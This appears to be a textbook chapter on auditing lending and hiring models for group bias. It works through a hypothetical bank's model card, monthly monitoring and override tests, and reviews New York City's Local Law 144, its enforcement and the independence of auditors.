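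Another method nearly eliminated the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly predicted success for students who succeeded. But the share of unsuccessful women it wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84%, and those women would not have been offered help. A buyer therefore needs to work out which prediction benefits people before trying to equalize predictions between groups.

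The exact figures come from a replica and may not apply to other systems. American lenders and employers face a further obstacle because most of these corrections treat people differently by group. They can more safely move a cut-off shared by all groups, correct the data they send to the vendor, or have staff review everyone who narrowly fails. They could also ask the vendor for several models of similar accuracy and test them on their own applicants.

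Anything more depends on the contract. McConvey and colleagues recommend requiring vendors to disclose their training data and choice of inputs, submit to regular audits, provide remedies when disparities exceed agreed limits, and let the buyer have the model retrained when circumstances change. They acknowledge that small institutions have little bargaining power and that audit rights often achieve little in practice. A buyer that can't obtain these terms can still refuse to base any decision on the score alone.

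## Reporting the audit and repeating it after launch

Adding rent records cut the bank's gap in wrong refusals from 15 points to 9 and raised its impact ratio from 0.625 to 0.68. Both results still miss the limits the bank set before it saw any results, which were a maximum gap of 5 points and a minimum ratio of 0.8. Readers need to see these limits because the improvements alone would make the problem seem solved.

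### What the report has to contain

Someone who took no part in the audit should be able to tell what the auditors tested, redo the main calculations and find the weak points. The auditors therefore state the question and the limits, and when they wrote them down. They identify the model version, the threshold and the product, and give the source and dates of the data. They list the groups they couldn't test and give the number of people whose group they don't know. For each measure they give counts, rates and an interval. They also describe what failed, what the company changed afterwards, who did the audit and who paid for it.

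In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found that these details were often missing from 116 audits that companies had published under Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring tools. In 86% of the audits, they couldn't find when the employer had first used the tool, and in 62% they couldn't find which jobs it was for. Without version numbers, they struggled to interpret changes in the ratios from 2023 to 2024, because the tool might have changed. Some tables gave a selection rate that didn't match the counts beside it, an error that readers can catch only if they have the counts.

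A *model card* is a summary of a page or two that stays with the model, as a datasheet stays with a dataset. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A short card for the bank's new model might look like this.

| Entry | Personal loan model, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Use | Approving or refusing personal loans; not for setting interest rates or credit limits |
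| Question | Does the model refuse creditworthy people in one group more often than in another? |
| Unit tested | The model's decisions at a threshold of 70, all branches; officers' reviews tested separately |
| Data | 2,000 applications from January to June 2024, with repayment followed for 24 months; the bank approved a random fifth of refusals to learn who would have repaid |
| Not tested | Religion and national origin (no data); people with public assistance income (31 applicants) |
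| Acceptance | Group A 85%, group B 58%; impact ratio 0.68 (interval 0.64 to 0.72); limit 0.8; failed |
| Wrong refusals | Group A 5%, group B 14%; gap 9 points (interval 3 to 15); limit 5; undecided |
| Loans repaid | Group A 90%, group B 89% |
| Changes | Version 1 had a ratio of 0.625 and a gap of 15 points; the bank added rent records |
| Open problem | Years at address still widens the gap; the bank is testing models without it |
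| Auditor | Outside firm, free to publish; the bank paid a fixed fee before seeing the results |
| Next audit | June 2027, or earlier if the model, threshold or applicants change |

The gap in wrong refusals is "undecided" because its interval includes values above and below the limit. If the bank knew for certain which refused applicants would have repaid, the interval would be about 6 to 12 points and the model would fail on this measure too. Sampling more refusals would probably settle whether the model fails.

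### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's guide to the law, sets out three conditions for using a covered tool to choose candidates for a job or promotion:

1. An independent auditor must have calculated the tool's selection or scoring rates and its impact ratios within the past year.
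2. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website.
3. The employer must tell candidates that it uses the tool. The notice explains how to ask for an alternative, but the employer has to provide one only where another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

Violations cost $500 to $1,500 a day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) notes that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

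The law leaves three important matters open, starting with coverage. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgment. Two employers can therefore use the same software and reach different conclusions about whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge either conclusion.

The second is the data, which an auditor may pool from many employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the pooled data came from the employer that had posted the audit. They also found reports from different employers with identical results. If an employer has too few records, the auditor may use test data instead, and in one such audit a random number generator produced the candidates' scores.

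Third, the law sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 has met its duty under this law, although it may still face a discrimination claim under another.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour per employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

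These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use a covered tool, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

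Nearly all the impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. That could mean that the tools treat groups fairly evenly, or that employers publish only good results. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, supports the second explanation with interviews. Auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Withholding an audit can be rational because the fine for a single continuous violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

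Gerchick and colleagues, with a much larger collection, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. An audit may contain a dozen or more ratios, so half of all audits can include a low one even if few ratios are low overall.

The published ratios also leave out applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and 83% of the audits had some. Suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 Black applicants, or 45%, and the highest rate for any group is 50%. The impact ratio is 0.90. If another 50 rejected applicants didn't state their race and all were Black, the rate would be 90 of 250, or 36%, and the ratio would be 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this worst case wherever an audit gave the number of people left out, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Assigning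 everyone left out to one group is extreme. When the researchers instead assumed that these people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share of ratios below 0.8 was 28%.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations,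 including better handling of complaints.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (August 2026) describes the Comptroller's findings but mentions no fine or change to the rules. It warns employers that little visible enforcement does not mean low risk.

The department may become more active. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's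 AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. More inspectors would help with missing notices and faulty calculations, but the law's definition would still let employers decide whether it covers them.

### Protecting the auditor's independence

Local Law 144 bars auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the companies involved. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024 and found that this rule left plenty of room to pressure auditors through access, payment, publication and the choice of criteria.

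The law places duties on employers, but vendors usually hold the data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted sharing it, sometimes citing confidentiality agreements. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least be able to submit cases of their own choosing and see the results. Auditors then know that the results come from the system itself, whereas a file of past decisions could have been edited or produced by another version. This access doesn't reveal how the company built the system, so auditors may also need documents.

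Regulators could also check the data behind completed audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) propose that regulators rerun the tests on a small random sample of audited systems, with the developer and the auditor present. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells audit software, but their proposal would expose careless auditors as well as dishonest clients.

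Many of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had worked for the same clients before, and some found advice more profitable than audits. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. For some early audits under Local Law 144, employers used another of their own departments and counted it as independent. An auditor paid in advance, as in the 2020 pymetrics audit, doesn't risk the fee by reporting bad news but may still want the next contract. Rotating auditors is a partial solution. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same client.

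Under Local Law 144 the employer posts the audit summary, so it can withhold an unfavorable one. Auditors could have the right to publish, as they did at pymetrics. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers instead submit every audit to the regulator, which would keep all of them, including old versions, on one public site.

*Criteria.* A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with published standards that neither of them can change for a particular audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* applies this idea to Local Law 144 with 14 fixed criteria. Eight concern the calculations and require the company, for example, to justify what it counts as a favorable outcome. The other six concern management, such as whether someone is responsible for bias and whether the company has assessed the risks. The auditor checks the company's evidence against each criterion,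 then publishes which criteria the company met, an overall result and an opinion.

Fixed criteria would prevent some of the worst practices that Groves and colleagues heard about. One auditor said the city's guidance on data was so loose that anyone acting in bad faith could pick the rows that gave the best results. Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. But a company could meet all 14 criteria with an impact ratio of 0.6, because they assess how it did the analysis and set no limit on the gap between groups. The framework also relies on the company to run the tests, with the auditor verifying the evidence. This is cheaper and keeps auditors from judging their own work, but it increases the risk of rubber-stamping. Several of the framework's authors work for BABL AI, which sells audits under the law, so they have an interest in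 the method.

### Do audits lend unearned credibility?

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none because it lets a company advertise a tool as fair, and there is evidence for this. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. One auditor passed tools for which most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. At pymetrics, models that went through a working check before launch still produced adverse impact at dozens of positions.

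Even a poor report gives outsiders something to check. Gerchick and colleagues could find that people were missing, results were duplicated and denominators were wrong only because employers had published their audits. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but other researchers had already saved a copy. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the process had made clients start documenting their systems. One called the law "the first pancake", expecting later laws to turn out better.

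Publication has helped researchers much more than applicants. The students in Wright and colleagues' study often clicked through nearly 20 pages without finding a report, and none of the reports they did find explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Disclosure is still a good reason to keep mandatory audits, provided the reports contain enough detail for others to find mistakes. It doesn't justify a certificate or a green label, which most readers will take as a verdict on the tool.

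### Testing again after launch

An annual audit can miss a change made a week later. Some laws also require a new assessment when the system changes. According to Cen and Alur, the EU's AI Act requires one whenever a company substantially modifies a high-risk system, and also requires monitoring after launch.

Between audits, the bank can track a few figures for each group every month.

| Monthly figure for each group | What a change might mean |
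|---|---|
| Number of applications | Advertising or a new branch has changed who applies |
| Average score and acceptance rate | The applicants, inputs or model have changed |
| Share of blanks in each input | A form or data supplier has changed |
| Main reasons for refusal | One input has begun to matter more |
| Share of refusals that officers reverse | Officers have begun to treat groups differently |
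| Missed payments in the first three months | The score no longer predicts repayment as well |

The last figure is an early substitute for the bank's real label, which takes 24 months to arrive. The bank should also keep approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, because those approvals are its only direct evidence of wrong refusals.

Monthly figures are noisy because the bank receives only about 167 applications a month from each group. Chance alone can easily move the gap in acceptance rates by 9 points. If the bank ran a significance test at the 5% level every month, it would have a nearly even chance of at least one false alarm a year. A jump in one month is a reason to look for a cause, but the bank can combine the last 6 or 12 months of data to decide whether the gap breaches its limit.

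A gap can reopen even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the company that supplies rent records loses access to small landlords, and half of the 80 reliable rent payers in group B who had narrowly qualified no longer have a record. The bank now refuses those 40 people, 34 of whom would have repaid. Wrong refusals in group B rise from 13.7% to 19.3%, and the gap returns to nearly 15 points. The bank would see more blank rent records in group B within a month, long before it could detect the problem from repayment data.

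The gap in wrong refusals can also widen because different people apply. If an advertising campaign brings in 500 more applicants from group B, all with a score of 20, the bank will refuse all of them, although 100 would repay. The gap rises from 9 points to 21, and the impact ratio falls from 0.68 to 0.45. The bank hasn't changed its decision on anyone who applied before, but its audit no longer describes the people it is judging. The bank may need new information about these applicants, as it did for the people who scored 60.

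Some changes call for a new audit before they take effect:

- *A new model version.* Any change to the inputs, the label or the training data can alter who gets refused, even if overall accuracy stays the same. A company that buys its model needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce such changes.
- *A new threshold.* The bank can recalculate the acceptance rates from stored scores in an afternoon. Lending only to people who scored 95 would have cut the first model's impact ratio from 0.625 to 0.50.
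- *A new use or market.* An audit of personal loans doesn't cover car loans, and an audit in one region may not hold in another. If the bank has no records of the new applicants, it can start with a small launch and audit that first.

Each new audit should use recent data. Gerchick and colleagues found that some 2024 audits appeared to cover the same period as the 2023 ones, so they could not have detected any change. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino recommend using only the last 12 months of data, which works for selection rates. But a lender that needs two years to learn who repaid has to use older records to measure wrong refusals.

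### Testing human overrides

Local Law 144 audits usually stop at the tool's output. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino report from their own audits that people's later decisions can significantly change the final result. To test the effect of those decisions, the company has to store, for each case, the model's recommendation, the final decision, the reviewer's identity and the reason for the decision.

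Suppose loan officers review everyone the new model refuses.

| Refusals that officers reversed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who narrowly missed | 10 of 50 (20%) | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| Applicants far below the threshold | 2 of 100 (2%) | 8 of 375 (2%) |
| All refused applicants | 12 of 150 (8%) | 17 of 420 (4%) |

Officers treat applicants with similar scores alike. The totals in the last row favor group A because more of group B's refusals are far below the threshold. Auditors should therefore compare reversals at similar scores. They should also compare how often officers refuse people with similar scores whom the model accepted, since those refusals are easy to overlook in a process designed to give applicants a second chance. Nine reversals are too few to rule out a moderate difference, so the auditors would combine several months of records.

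The auditors can also check how the reversed cases turned out. If 60% of the group A applicants whose rejections officers reversed repay their loans, compared with 85% of those from group B, the officers may be holding group B to a higher standard. A more direct test is to have a second officer review a random sample of the files already reviewed, with names and addresses hidden. If group B's reversal rate rises in this second review and group A's doesn't, the first officers were probably reacting to the names or addresses.

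Override records can also help show whether a law like New York's covers a tool. An employer may say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many, but that would be hard to believe if they departed from the tool's recommendation in only 1% of cases.
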